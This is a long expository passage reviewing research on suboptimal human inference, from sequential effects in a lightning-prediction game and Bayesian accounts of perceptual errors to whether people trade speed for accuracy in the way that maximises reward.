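In both accounts, the person's belief moves back toward its starting point between outcomes, so older evidence counts for less. Someone who expects changes mixes in a little of their original belief each time, in case the odds have just changed. In the other account, the precision cost flattens the whole belief. The factor of 0.57 in the reaction times could come from expecting a change every four trials or, equally, from a cost weight of 0.75, since 1/1.75 is 0.57.

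In *Human Inferences about Sequences*, Meyniel, Maheu and Dehaene (2016) compared two models of how people predict the next outcome in a sequence. One model makes exact inferences for a person who believes the underlying probabilities can change. In the other, the influence of past outcomes fades at a fixed rate. They tested both on data from two earlier studies of the P300, a brain response that is stronger for surprising events. The exact model explained 75 percent of the variation in one study and 88 percent in the other, while the fixed-rate model explained 77 and 89 percent. They conclude that the data can't distinguish the models.

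The models differ most when an outcome breaks a long run. Someone who believes in change will then suspect that the odds have just changed and discard much of the old evidence, whereas the precision cost makes evidence fade at the same rate whatever happens. Suppose one person expects a change with probability 0.1 per trial, and another has a cost weight of 0.18. If both start with no information and see ten As in a row, each will give A about an 85 percent chance of coming next. After a single B, the person who believes in change will lower this to 60 percent, and the person with the precision cost only to 72 percent. Runs this long are rare in experiments where the two outcomes are equally likely, which helps explain why the models are so hard to tell apart there.

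### Predicting lightning

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues tested their account with a game in which 20 people predicted which of two rods lightning would strike. Each person visited ten towns, watching 200 strikes in each and then predicting another 200, with one second for each prediction. The odds were fixed within a town, but nobody told the players this or how the game chose the rod. Across towns, the probability that lightning would strike a given rod ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

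Players chose the more likely rod more often than probability matching predicts, but not every time. When a rod had a 55 percent chance of being struck, for example, they chose it about 60 percent of the time.

At every probability, players were more likely to predict a rod if lightning had just struck it. The strike before that usually had the same effect, but the strike three back sometimes had the opposite effect. With the rods labeled A and B, players were less likely to predict A after the sequence A-B-A than after B-B-A. This difference was statistically significant at eight of the 19 probabilities, all between 0.25 and 0.75, and most of the other differences were in the same direction.

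Players who keep track of what tends to follow each outcome would behave like this. After A-B-A, they have just seen a strike on A followed by one on B, so they expect B again. After B-B-A, they have no recent example of what follows A.

Prat-Carrabin and colleagues compared the precision cost with an unpredictability cost, under which less predictable environments are harder to represent. Under the unpredictability cost, a person's belief does settle, but on odds that are too extreme. With a cost weight of 0.5, for instance, they would come to believe that a true probability of 0.7 is about 0.81. If they also track what follows each outcome, the cost gives them a lasting false belief that the latest outcome affects the next one.

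| Cost and what the person tracks | Effect of the latest strike | Effect of the first strike in A-B-A |
|---|---|---|
| Precision cost, how often each rod is struck | Attraction | Attraction |
| Precision cost, what follows each outcome | Attraction | Repulsion at most probabilities |
| Unpredictability cost, how often each rod is struck | Almost none | Almost none |
| Unpredictability cost, what follows each outcome | Attraction | None or attraction |
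| What players did | Attraction | Repulsion, clearest near even odds |

Only models that combine the precision cost with tracking what follows each outcome reproduce the repulsion. Yet when Prat-Carrabin and colleagues fitted eight models to each player's predictions, a model with an unpredictability cost fitted best for 60 percent of players and one with a precision cost for 40 percent. Players in both groups showed the repulsion, including those whose best-fitting model can't produce it. For more than two thirds of players, combining the two costs in one model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter.

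In its simplest form, which considers only the previous outcome, the model that reproduces the repulsion also predicts that the latest strike has a stronger pull at extreme odds than at even ones, but across all players the pull was weaker at extreme odds. The repulsion is still good evidence that people track which outcomes follow which, though no single model in the study accounts for all of their behavior.

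### What the experiment rules out

The results rule out the idea that players assume fixed odds, remember everything and incur no cost for precision. After hundreds of strikes, such players would hardly react to the latest one. More practice with the same odds did not seem to weaken the sequential effects, which Prat-Carrabin and colleagues found to be much the same in the first 100 predictions in each town as in the last 100. The repulsion is also evidence against the idea that players track only how often each rod is struck. Many players tended to repeat their last response, but allowing for this habit left the best-fitting type of cost unchanged for 84 percent of them.

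The experiment does not rule out that participants believed the odds were changing. Neither the eight models nor those that combine both costs explicitly include such a belief. During peer review, the editors asked for a comparison with other explanations of sequential effects. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues replied that the comparison already included fading-memory models, because the precision cost produces one. They agreed with another reviewer that for this task the two accounts are "identical at the algorithmic level".

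The reply is fair for models in which evidence fades at a fixed rate, but it means the precision-cost model's success supports both accounts equally. The repulsion also supports both equally, since someone who thought the odds might change would also rely on what followed A in recent examples. Prat-Carrabin and colleagues found that players with a high precision cost in towns with moderate odds also tended to have one in towns with extreme odds (a correlation of 0.75). A stable personal belief about how often odds change could produce the same correlation.

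They did not fit the exact model of belief in change, which predicts a sharper reaction to a broken run. The game would suit this comparison because long runs are common in towns with extreme odds. At a probability of 0.9, about a third of sequences of ten strikes hit the same rod every time. The data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison without a new experiment.

### Changing the belief or the cost

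Prat-Carrabin and colleagues suggest showing people all the outcomes at once, so that the idea of change over time no longer applies. They expect people who believe in change to become accurate, and people with a precision cost to remain too uncertain. But the difference would be small, because the cost would flatten the belief only once. If someone with a cost weight of 0.1 saw 70 As and 30 Bs together, their estimate of the chance of A would be 69.6 percent with or without the cost, and the cost would increase their uncertainty about it by only about 5 percent. A researcher would have to measure people's confidence very precisely to detect this.

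One reviewer proposed varying the reward for correct predictions. If higher pay halved the cost weight from 0.1 to 0.05, a player's effective memory would grow from 10 outcomes to 20, and the latest strike's effect on predictions would fall from 7.6 to 4.3 percentage points. If players instead rely on recent outcomes because they believe the chance of a strike changes, higher pay gives them no reason to use a longer memory. The study did not test this, because players in the lightning game earned nothing for correct predictions. Higher pay can also make people choose the likelier option more consistently without changing what they believe, so researchers would have to separate the two effects.

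A more direct test would change what people believe about the odds. One group could learn convincingly that the odds are fixed, for example by drawing balls from a closed jar and putting each one back, while another group saw the same outcomes without an explanation. If believing that the odds change were the only cause, the latest outcome's effect on the informed group's predictions should fall to about half a percentage point after 200 draws. If the precision cost were the only cause, the effect should not fall. A partial fall would suggest that both contribute. Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, found that how accurately people update their estimates depends partly on what they know about the task beforehand, so this kind of information can affect their estimates.

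Telling people that the odds change would be less useful, because both accounts predict that it would shorten their memory. Someone with a precision cost could sensibly respond by discarding old evidence even faster. The two accounts make different predictions only when researchers try to lengthen people's memory. The researchers would also need to check that the informed group believed the odds were fixed.

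If the effect did shrink, a defender of the effort-based account might reply that people put more effort into forming precise beliefs when the odds are fixed, because those beliefs stay useful for longer. That idea is reasonable, but it would need a new model, because the trade-off between accuracy and effort in the published one does not depend on how long a belief will stay useful.

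## Errors in perception: wrong prior, wrong goal or imprecise computation

Players in the lightning game saw every strike clearly and only had to guess where the next one would fall. In perception experiments, people judge something they can barely see or hear, such as whether a faint pattern tilts left or right. Experimenters decide how often each answer is correct and set the penalty for each mistake, so they can calculate the best response. People may fall short of it because they hold a false belief, pursue a goal the experimenters did not expect, or have brains that calculate imprecisely.

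### Four places to look for an error

Researchers usually compare people with a Bayesian observer, an imagined perceiver that combines uncertain evidence with its prior by Bayes' rule and then picks the response with the lowest expected loss. Rahnev and Denison divide this observer into four components. The likelihood, l(s | x), is how probable the signal x in the observer's brain would be if s were the true state of the world. The prior probability of s is π(s). The cost function, L(s, a), is the loss from taking action a when s is true. The decision rule turns these three into a response, and the best rule picks the action with the smallest value of

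Σₛ l(s | x) × π(s) × L(s, a)

An error can start in the likelihood, the prior, the cost function or the decision rule. Someone who says "left" too often may see leftward motion less reliably than rightward motion, which changes the likelihood. Faint moving objects look slower than they are, perhaps because the visual system has a prior for slow motion, although later experiments have challenged this explanation. Someone looking for a faint light may say "no" too often because their cost function penalizes a mistaken "yes", which feels like lying. And people who judge strong and weak signals in the same session seem to apply one compromise decision rule to both, although each needs a different rule.

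It is rarely obvious which component is at fault. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed the answers of 17 people who judged the tilt of a pattern on four days. The answers were significantly biased toward one direction in 57 of the 68 sessions, and people tended to keep the same bias from day to day. In another data set, people learned which button stood for which direction only after the display had gone, and 12 of 21 still favored one direction, so a preference for one button can't be the whole explanation. Those 12 may have expected one direction more often, cared more about getting it right, or seen the two directions differently.

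### Why a wrong prior looks like a wrong goal

Suppose a parent in bed hears a faint sound that could be the baby or the cat. It produces a signal x in the parent's brain, which is higher the more the sound resembles a cry. Cries produce signals that average 1, cat sounds produce signals that average −1, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The parent should get up if

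l(cry | x) × π(cry) × L(missed cry) > l(cat | x) × π(cat) × L(needless trip)

For these bell curves, l(cry | x) / l(cat | x) equals exp(2x/σ²). The parent should therefore get up whenever x is above the criterion

−(σ²/2) × ln[ π(cry)/π(cat) × L(missed cry)/L(needless trip) ]

The criterion depends on the priors and the losses only through the product of their ratios. If σ is 1, a parent who thinks both sounds equally likely and both mistakes equally bad has a criterion of 0. Believing that cries are three times as common lowers it to −0.55, and so does minding a missed cry three times as much as a needless trip. A parent for whom each ratio is about 1.7 would also have a criterion of −0.55. These three parents get up for the same sounds, so, as with the shoppers, watching them for longer would not tell them apart.

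Imprecise computation acts like a larger σ, so it causes more mistakes of both kinds, whereas a shifted criterion reduces one kind and increases the other.

| Parent | Gets up for cries | Gets up for the cat | Thinks a cry this likely at the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, equal losses | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| Expects three times as many cries | 94% | 33% | 50% |
| Minds missed cries three times as much | 94% | 33% | 25% |
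| Imprecise (σ of 1.5) | 75% | 25% | 50% |

### How to tell beliefs from values

The last column suggests that we could tell the parents apart by asking how likely they think it is that the sound was the baby. The parent who expects more cries gets up only when a cry seems more likely than not, while the parent who minds missing them gets up even when the chance seems only a little over 25 percent. People do not report such probabilities very accurately. According to Rahnev and Denison, they tend to be overconfident in hard tasks and underconfident in easy ones. But those errors mostly move estimates toward or away from 50 percent, and should seldom move them across it.

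An experimenter could also tell the parents how often the baby really cries, which would change the behavior only of the parent who wrongly expects more cries. Adding the same fine for either mistake would change the behavior only of the other parent. Suppose that parent loses 3 from a missed cry and 1 from a needless trip, and the fine is 9. The losses become 12 and 10, so their ratio falls from 3 to 1.2 and the criterion rises from −0.55 to −0.09. For the parent who expects more cries, both losses rise from 1 to 10, so their ratio and the criterion stay the same.

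People who look for a faint signal say "yes" more often when researchers raise the pay. Rahnev and Denison consider this puzzling, because multiplying all the payoffs by the same number should not move the criterion. One possible explanation is that people privately dislike false alarms, since a false alarm feels like lying. This dislike would matter less as the pay rises, so people should become more willing to say "yes" only until their criterion is neutral.

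Most studies find that people move their criterion too little when one answer is correct more often than the other. They usually move it even less when one answer pays more, although the best criterion is the same in both cases. Rahnev and Denison describe a proposal by Maddox and Bohil that people want to be right as well as to earn money. Suppose one correct answer pays 3, the other pays 1, and being right is worth another 2. The effective ratio is then 5 to 3, and in the example above the criterion should move by only 0.26 instead of 0.55. If the payments are equal and one answer is three times as common, adding 2 to both payments leaves them equal, so the criterion should move the full distance.

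The wish to be right therefore can't explain why people also move their criterion too little when one answer is more common. They may not know exactly how common it is, or they may have little to gain by moving the criterion further. When one answer is three times as common as the other, the best criterion gives 87.3 percent correct answers, and a criterion moved only half as far gives 86.6 percent. A person would need thousands of trials to notice the difference. *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (2020) raises a similar possibility, that people are "optimally lazy" and deviate from the best response where doing so hardly affects their reward.

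### Errors in the calculation itself

If people's only problem were a false prior, showing them the correct one should remove their errors. In *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014) displayed the prior on the screen so that participants didn't have to learn it. Participants' answers still varied more than they should have, which the researchers attribute mainly to noisy estimates of the prior's features and to noise in the decision itself.

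*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) measured how much of people's error arises when they combine evidence. Participants saw sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second. All the cards in a sequence came from one of two decks. Both decks contained every tilt, but each had more cards near its own typical tilt. Participants had to name the deck, and the best method is to add up the evidence from all the cards.

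Mistakes could enter when people saw the cards, combined the evidence or chose a response. Variability rose steadily with the number of cards. Errors in choosing the response can't explain this rise, because they happen once per sequence and should add as much variability after 2 cards as after 16. Poor vision could explain it only if people needed a difference of about 21 degrees to tell two tilts apart reliably, but they needed only 2.4 degrees when Drugowitsch and colleagues tested them on single cards. Imprecise inference accounted for 89 percent of the variability in one experiment and 96 percent in another. On its own, it would have made 13 and 16 percent of choices differ from the best ones, compared with about 2 percent for vision and 3 percent for response selection.

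Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart found a similar gap in a later experiment with a related task, described in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*. Participants were right 77 percent of the time, while optimal inference with the same visual errors would have been right 87 percent of the time.

Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, studied a search task that earlier researchers thought people performed almost optimally. Thirty people looked at four ellipses and said whether one was a target. Targets usually tilted clockwise and the others counterclockwise, but in most conditions the two ranges of tilt overlapped. Some displays lasted 67 milliseconds, and others stayed until the person answered. In the brief displays, some ellipses were rounder than others, which made their tilt harder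 to see, so a Bayesian observer would give them less weight.

On average, people's ability to distinguish displays with a target from those without one was 18.1 percent below the best possible, given how well they could see. For brief displays, the best of 14 models was an imperfect Bayesian observer, which weighs the evidence correctly but adds random error and possibly a constant bias to the result. It did better than a flawless Bayesian observer, two versions that ignored differences in how clearly each ellipse could be seen, and ten models based on simpler rules. For displays with no time limit, it did about as well as an imperfect version of one simple rule, under which people answer "yes" if the most clockwise ellipse tilts far enough. The ellipses in those displays were all equally clear, and in that case the two models make nearly the same predictions.

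Stengård and van den Berg attribute 93 percent of the lost performance to imperfect computation when people had unlimited time, but only 27 percent when the display was brief and visual noise mattered more. These estimates depend on how freely the model can assign errors to other causes. They limited how many trials the Bayesian models could treat as guesses due to inattention, and how far the models' estimates of visual noise could differ from those in a separate test. Without these limits, the shortfall fell from 18.1 to 11.7 percent, and the share of trials treated as guesses rose from 4 to 14 percent, with more than half for some people.

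"Imperfect computation" also covers errors other than imprecision. Stengård and van den Berg simulated observers with random noise in their calculations, others who overestimated how much the tilts varied, and others who misjudged their own vision. These faults distorted the final judgment in nearly the same way, so the researchers could not distinguish them by fitting models. Some of the 18.1 percent may therefore come from false beliefs about the task. The researchers suggest collecting confidence ratings to separate the causes.

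### Random errors and consistent ones

In *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argue that in complex tasks, most of the variability in answers comes from calculations that are the same every time but wrong, rather than from noise in the brain.

They give the example of a politician who receives two polls every week, one of 900 people and one of 100. The best estimate gives the large poll nine times the weight of the small one. A politician who wrongly assumes that the polls are the same size will take a simple average. If true support stays at 60 percent, the best estimate typically misses by about 1.5 percentage points and the simple average by about 2.6. The extra error arises because the politician's false belief leads them to give too much weight to chance variation in the small poll, not because they add any randomness of their own. *Suboptimal human inference can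 invert the bias-variance trade-off* (2022) likewise distinguishes this kind of oversensitivity to particular observations from noise in the person.

Beck and colleagues also point out that random noise in individual neurons largely averages out over a large population if it is independent across neurons. Adding neurons does not remove the error from a wrong weighting. In a task such as recognizing a car from any angle, the exact calculation is so long that the brain has to approximate it.

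A person with a consistent bias should give the same answer each time they see the same evidence. In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues tested this by repeating sequences of cards without telling participants. People often gave a different answer the second time. Based on how often this happened, the researchers estimated that about a third of the lost performance came from consistent biases, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards, and two thirds from random variation. The proportions were about the same whether the repetitions were close together or far apart, so a gradual change of strategy probably doesn't explain the variation.

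This is strong evidence that fixed mistakes do not cause most errors in the card task. Beck and colleagues could reply that a wrong calculation can greatly amplify a small amount of noise in vision, so that even identical cards lead to different answers. In one of their simulations, the responses of a detector designed for the wrong pattern varied 54 times as much as those of the right detector to the same slightly noisy images. They propose testing people with moving stripes and moving dots that contain the same amount of information. The brain probably analyzes stripes more efficiently, so people should be more variable with dots if poor approximations cause the variability, and equally variable with both if internal noise causes it. Approximations may also matter more in recognizing objects than in the card task, which is simple, with two decks and clear patterns.

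In their 2025 review, Sanborn and colleagues accept that most of the variability in the card task arises during computation. They recommend asking people for numerical estimates, because choices between two answers reveal little about the form of the noise. Quite different kinds of noise produce almost the same choices. Sanborn and colleagues attribute the noise to sampling. Stengård and van den Berg had tested a sampling model with independent samples, as in the account by Vul and colleagues, and it fitted better than the flawless Bayesian observer but worse than the imperfect one. This is only weak evidence against Sanborn and colleagues' proposal, because in theirs each sample depends on the one before.

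### People who do not know how imprecise they are

A person who knows their judgment is unreliable should rely more on prior knowledge. In the parent example, the best criterion moves in proportion to σ². If cries are three times as common as cat sounds, it is −0.55 when σ is 1 and −1.24 when σ is 1.5.

*Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (Herce Castañón et al., 2019) tested whether people make this adjustment. Participants saw eight striped patterns for 150 milliseconds and judged whether their average tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise. The researchers made the task harder either by making the patterns faint, so that each was hard to see, or by varying their tilts, so that they were hard to average. The two changes reduced accuracy about equally. On some trials, a cue told participants that one direction had a 75 percent chance of being correct.

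Participants relied more on the cue when the patterns were faint, as they should have. When the tilts varied, they relied on it less than in the easy condition. They were also more confident with varied tilts than with faint patterns, although they were right equally often. In another experiment, participants could skip a judgment and take a 75 percent chance of being marked correct instead. They skipped less often when the tilts varied, again with no difference in accuracy.

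These results fit people who are unaware of the noise that averaging adds. Such people would appear to use the cue less because researchers measure a criterion relative to the total noise. Under the formula, a parent who knows that σ has risen from 1 to 1.5 moves the criterion from 0.55 to 0.82 standard deviations from neutral. One who still thinks σ is 1 leaves the criterion where it was, which is now only 0.37 standard deviations from neutral.

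Herce Castañón and colleagues checked whether participants had failed to notice that the tilts varied. Participants could usually say whether the tilts had varied, but they relied on the cue no better when they were right. Keeping the variation constant for a whole block of trials did not help either, even with feedback after every answer. People had also not looked at only a few of the patterns, since they did no better with four patterns than with eight. It is less clear that people understand the noise in their own vision, because they may only have learned from everyday life that faint things are hard to judge.

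Herce Castañón and colleagues describe this as having the wrong model of oneself. The imprecision is a limit on computation, and not knowing about it is a false belief. An analyst who overlooks the false belief will misread the person's behavior. For example, a parent with a σ of 1.5 may keep the criterion at −0.55. If the analyst assumes that the parent knows σ, the formula gives a combined ratio of priors and losses of 1.6 instead of 3. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the parent doubts that cries are so common, or cares more about staying in bed than about missing a cry.

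### Counting effort as a cost

People might be imprecise because precision is not worth the effort. In *Inclusion of neural effort in cost function can explain perceptual decision suboptimality*, a commentary on Rahnev and Denison's article, Shimansky and Dounskaia (2019) propose keeping the idea that perception is optimal and adding the effort of processing information to the cost function. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, similarly attributes people's inconsistent choices between goods to an optimal trade-off between how precisely the brain represents values and the energy this takes. Even noise blindness might save effort. Herce Castañón and colleagues suggest that taking every source of noise into account could make decisions too slow.

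If the effort needed for a given level of precision doesn't depend on the stakes, higher stakes should make people more precise, just as they should make people draw more samples. In the example of the parent, reducing σ from 1.5 to 1 raises accuracy from 75 to 84 percent. That improvement is worth about 9 cents if a correct answer pays $1 and 94 cents if it pays $10, so someone who would need at least 20 cents to justify the extra effort should make it only at $10.

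Drugowitsch and colleagues believe their participants inferred almost as precisely as they could. They note that accuracy did not change during the experiment, that participants perceived single cards as well as people in other studies did, and that their model allowed for lapses of attention. This makes boredom and fatigue unlikely, but participants could have made a constant, moderate effort. None of the three experiments varied the reward for accuracy. Dean and Neligh's participants became more accurate when the reward rose, but they had no time limit.

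Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest changing the speed of the cards to find out where the noise comes from. Faster cards should reduce errors if the noise builds up while people hold the evidence in memory, but increase them if the brain can process only a limited amount at once. In the second case, people could gain precision by taking longer over each card, and their errors would depend partly on how much they value their time.

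## Whether people trade speed for accuracy optimally

In the card task the computer set the pace, but in many perception experiments people choose when to answer. They can make fewer mistakes by taking longer, but then have time for fewer decisions. Researchers can calculate which balance of speed and accuracy would earn the most, and they usually find that people are too slow. This is evidence against the idea that people make mistakes to save effort, because someone saving effort would answer too soon.

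### Collecting evidence up to a threshold

In the standard task, a cloud of dots appears on a screen. Some dots drift together to the left or right while the others jump about at random, and the viewer presses a key on deciding which way the cloud is moving. The drift-diffusion model treats the decision as a running total of noisy evidence. If the dots are moving right, the total x changes in each short interval dt by

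dx = A dt + c dW

where A is the average rate at which evidence for "right" builds up, dW is random noise and c is the size of that noise. The viewer answers "right" when the total reaches the decision threshold z, and wrongly answers "left" if noise carries the total down to −z first.

A higher threshold makes errors rarer but takes longer to reach. Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010), in *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate*, use these formulas for the error rate E and the average decision time T:

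E = 1 / (1 + exp(2Az/c²))

T = (z/A) × (1 − 2E)

Researchers can work backwards from a person's errors and response times to estimate the threshold that person is using.

### The threshold that earns the most

The reward rate is the number of correct answers per unit of time. If errors carry no penalty, it is

(1 − E) / (T + D)

where D is the rest of the trial, which includes the time for seeing the dots and pressing the key as well as the delay before the next cloud. With a very low threshold the viewer wastes trials on errors, and with a very high one they waste time. At the best threshold, E and T satisfy an equation that no longer contains A, c or z, which Bogacz and colleagues call the optimal performance curve:

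T/D = 1 / [ 1/(E × ln((1 − E)/E)) + 1/(1 − 2E) ]

For example, at an error rate of 10 percent, ln(0.9/0.1) is 2.197, so the two terms in the brackets are 4.55 and 1.25. They add up to 5.80, so T/D is about 0.17. Someone who uses the best threshold and makes errors on 10 percent of trials therefore spends about 17 percent as long deciding as on the rest of the trial.

The ratio peaks at about 0.19, when the error rate is near 18 percent, and falls to zero at both ends of the curve. *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* (Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues, 2014) explains that very clear motion takes little time to recognize, and that a viewer should guess at once when the motion is pure noise, because looking longer doesn't help. The curve is the same for every person and difficulty only in this simple version of the model. If the rate of evidence varies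 from trial to trial, for instance, the best curve depends on how much it varies.

Suppose the rest of the trial lasts 1.3 seconds, and a viewer errs on 10 percent of trials but takes 0.40 seconds to decide instead of 0.22. This viewer is too cautious. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter would cut the decision time to 0.25 seconds and raise the error rate to 16 percent, which is the best balance for someone who sees the dots this well. But it would only raise the average number of correct answers in 100 seconds from 52.9 to 54.0.

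Higher pay would not justify the extra caution. If each correct answer earns r, the viewer earns r × (1 − E) / (T + D) per second. Because r multiplies the whole expression, the same threshold is best whether a correct answer pays 1 cent or $100. Raising all the stakes also did not change the best strategy for the person with 100 seconds to make decisions.

### Most people start out too slow

Bogacz and colleagues tested in two experiments whether people choose the best threshold. On average, participants were slower and more accurate than they should have been. The 30 to 50 percent who earned the most did fit the theory. They also fit its less obvious prediction that adding a delay only after errors should change the threshold as much as adding the same delay after every answer. Some people can evidently find a good threshold, but choosing the highest earners also selects people whose usual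 level of caution happened to suit the task.

Practice helps people trade speed for accuracy more optimally. Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, trained 17 people for 13 to 15 daily sessions, paying them 2 cents for each correct answer and nothing for errors. The participants favored accuracy too much at first, but this bias shrank considerably with practice, and when the motion was clear they ended up close to the optimal curve. They used one threshold for most levels of difficulty instead of adjusting it to each. This made them too slow when the motion was hard to see, but reduced their earnings very little.

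Older people tend to be more cautious than younger people. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* (Evans, Bennett and Brown, 2018) summarizes two studies by Starns and Ratcliff in which younger participants came closer to the best threshold than older ones, although both groups were too cautious overall. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, also finds that older adults' thresholds are higher, by about 0.73 standard deviations. The difference may not be a fixed effect of an aging brain, since *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making* describes a study in which practice brought older people's thresholds close to those of younger people.

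All these estimates depend on which model is fitted to the data. Goldfarb and colleagues fitted data from the dot task with a model in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and without noise during the trial. By that model's estimates, people were most cautious when the motion was hardest to see, whereas by the drift-diffusion model's estimates they were least cautious then.

### Slower tasks and different formats

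People may look too cautious because experiments move so quickly. In most of the experiments that Evans and colleagues reviewed, the next trial began within a second or two of an answer, which makes a low threshold best. They therefore ran a slower version with 79 students, waiting 0.8 seconds after a correct answer and 2.6 seconds after an error before starting the next trial. The students were too cautious at first, but in the second half of the experiment their average threshold was about right. Of the 79 students, 24 were best described as too cautious, 24 as too hasty and 21 as optimal, while the results for the other ten were unclear.

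An average close to the optimum does not show that people worked out what the task required. With these delays, the optimal error rate for the viewer in the example is only 8 percent. Someone who kept the same threshold and made 10 percent errors would therefore go from too cautious to slightly too hasty. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a preferred level of caution that happened to suit this task.

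Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, tested whether the format of the experiment matters. Some participants had one minute per block and could fit in more decisions by answering faster. Others made 40 decisions per block however long they took, so they could get the most correct answers by being extremely careful, though this lowered their reward rate. If people are too slow because they try to get as many answers right as possible, a time limit should correct the problem.

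But in the first two experiments, participants with a time limit were no closer to the best threshold than those with a fixed number of decisions. In the third, the time-limited group came closer, but only that group was told to ignore their errors. Every group in all three experiments was too cautious on average. Taylor and colleagues may have overstated this caution somewhat by excluding the 21 percent of participants who got fewer than 60 percent of answers right. Someone who could hardly see the motion would earn the most by guessing quickly, so the exclusions probably removed some people who were too hasty or even optimal.

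### Making time more costly

In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) directly changed the penalty for taking longer to decide. Four people gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error, and tried to earn as many points per minute as possible. Once they had settled into the task, Kira and colleagues secretly added deadlines to half the trials. If someone missed the deadline, the trial ended without a score, just as it did when they looked away from the center of the screen.

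All four people became faster. When there was no real motion, their response times in trials without a deadline fell by 34 percent on average, compared with 9 percent for the clearest motion. Three of them sped up sharply in the first session, after only 9 to 12 canceled trials. When Kira and colleagues removed the deadlines, three people slowed down again, though not all the way. They may have still believed that a trial could end suddenly, which would be another case of a false belief persisting after its cause was gone.

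Kira and colleagues also estimated how each person's threshold changed during a decision. A constant threshold is best when every trial is equally hard, but in this experiment the difficulty varied. A viewer who has looked for a while without reaching the threshold is probably facing a hard trial and has less to gain from continuing, so the threshold should fall. The estimated thresholds did fall, and more steeply once the deadlines made time more valuable. People earned about 99 percent of the most they could have, before and after the change. But the overly cautious viewer in the example earns 98 percent, so the change in behavior is better evidence than the earnings that people respond to the value of time.

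Studies like this have to infer the threshold from many trials. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, measured it directly by showing the evidence on screen. Participants watched a pigeon wander from the center toward one of two piles of seeds, and pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it would reach. The threshold was the pigeon's distance from the center when they pressed the key. Each block allowed 600 steps in total, so waiting longer on one decision left fewer steps for others.

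When errors cost nothing, quick guesses earned the most. When each error cost four coins, people raised their thresholds, as they should have. They also used higher thresholds in blocks where the pigeon's path was less informative. But when informative and uninformative paths were mixed unpredictably, they used about the same threshold for both, although different thresholds would have earned more. Their thresholds hardly fell during a decision, unlike those in the experiment by Kira and colleagues.

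Kalburge and colleagues conclude that people look for a threshold that is good enough. The payment may have encouraged this, because participants received a $1 bonus for each block in which they collected at least 80 percent of the coins an ideal player would have earned. Anyone who reached 80 percent had no financial reason to improve.

### Explaining the extra caution

The viewer who takes 0.40 seconds and errs on 10 percent of trials could be acting optimally by some other standard. If an error feels as bad as losing about half the reward for a correct answer, the viewer's threshold is best. It is also best for a viewer who doesn't mind errors but thinks the rest of the trial lasts 2.3 seconds instead of 1.3. A viewer who has not yet found the best threshold may behave the same way without acting optimally by any standard. Higher pay and harder tasks can help distinguish these explanations.

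| Reason for taking 0.40 seconds | Decision time if the pay doubles | Decision time in a harder task, at 30 percent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes errors | 0.33 seconds | 0.46 seconds |
| Overestimates the rest of the trial | 0.40 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| Has not found the best threshold | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

A dislike of errors, like a dislike of false alarms, matters less as the pay rises. In the harder task, the best time for someone who only wants to maximize earnings is 0.20 seconds, so both viewers are too slow, especially the one who dislikes errors.

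Balci and colleagues found that a model in which people dislike errors fitted their participants better than one in which people care only about the reward rate. This dislike can't be a fixed preference, though, because it shrank greatly with practice. A dislike of errors would also explain why participants were too slow on the hardest trials, but so would using one threshold for every difficulty.

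People might consistently overestimate the delay between trials, as in the table, but evidence from other decisions suggests they underestimate it. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, argue that people and animals give too little weight to time spent outside the activity they are considering. If viewers underestimated the delay between trials, they would set their thresholds too low.

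People's estimates of the delay might also be right on average but imprecise. Some caution is then sensible, because a threshold that is too low reduces earnings more than one that is too high by the same amount. In the example, a threshold 50 percent above the best one lowers earnings by 3.5 percent, and one 50 percent below lowers them by 6.4 percent. Balci and colleagues also measured how precisely their participants judged time, and they think this uncertainty can explain the slight excess caution that remained after practice.

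A test with deadlines gave this idea less support. In *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014) gave ten people 0.8 or 1 second to answer. People who judge time poorly should start lowering their thresholds earlier, to avoid missing the deadline. The researchers found no such relationship, and slow answers were only slightly less accurate than fast ones. They suggest that decisions this short leave no time to adjust the threshold. The result therefore counts against careful adjustment of the threshold during a decision, but not against choosing a generally higher threshold in advance.

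Incomplete learning fits the effect of practice well. The viewer in the example would need more than an hour and a half with each threshold to tell from their earnings alone that the lower one was better. That is longer than a single session, and longer than the 65 to 75 minutes in total that Balci and colleagues' participants spent on each level of difficulty. Advice can speed up learning. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Evans and Brown in which people came close to the best threshold after specific feedback on how to change their behavior, although they remained slightly too cautious. But Taylor and colleagues also point out that practice can lower thresholds by making people tired or bored, so faster answers in later blocks don't prove that people have learned.

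The burden of deliberating, whether constant or rising during a decision, cannot explain the extra caution, because any added burden is a reason to stop sooner. A rising burden can explain why someone settles for less evidence after a long wait, but not why they wait too long on average. Wanting to finish the experiment quickly would also make people too hasty. The experiments on deadlines and penalties rule out a threshold that people cannot change. The comparison of formats makes it unlikely that most of the caution comes from trying to maximize correct answers in a fixed number of trials.

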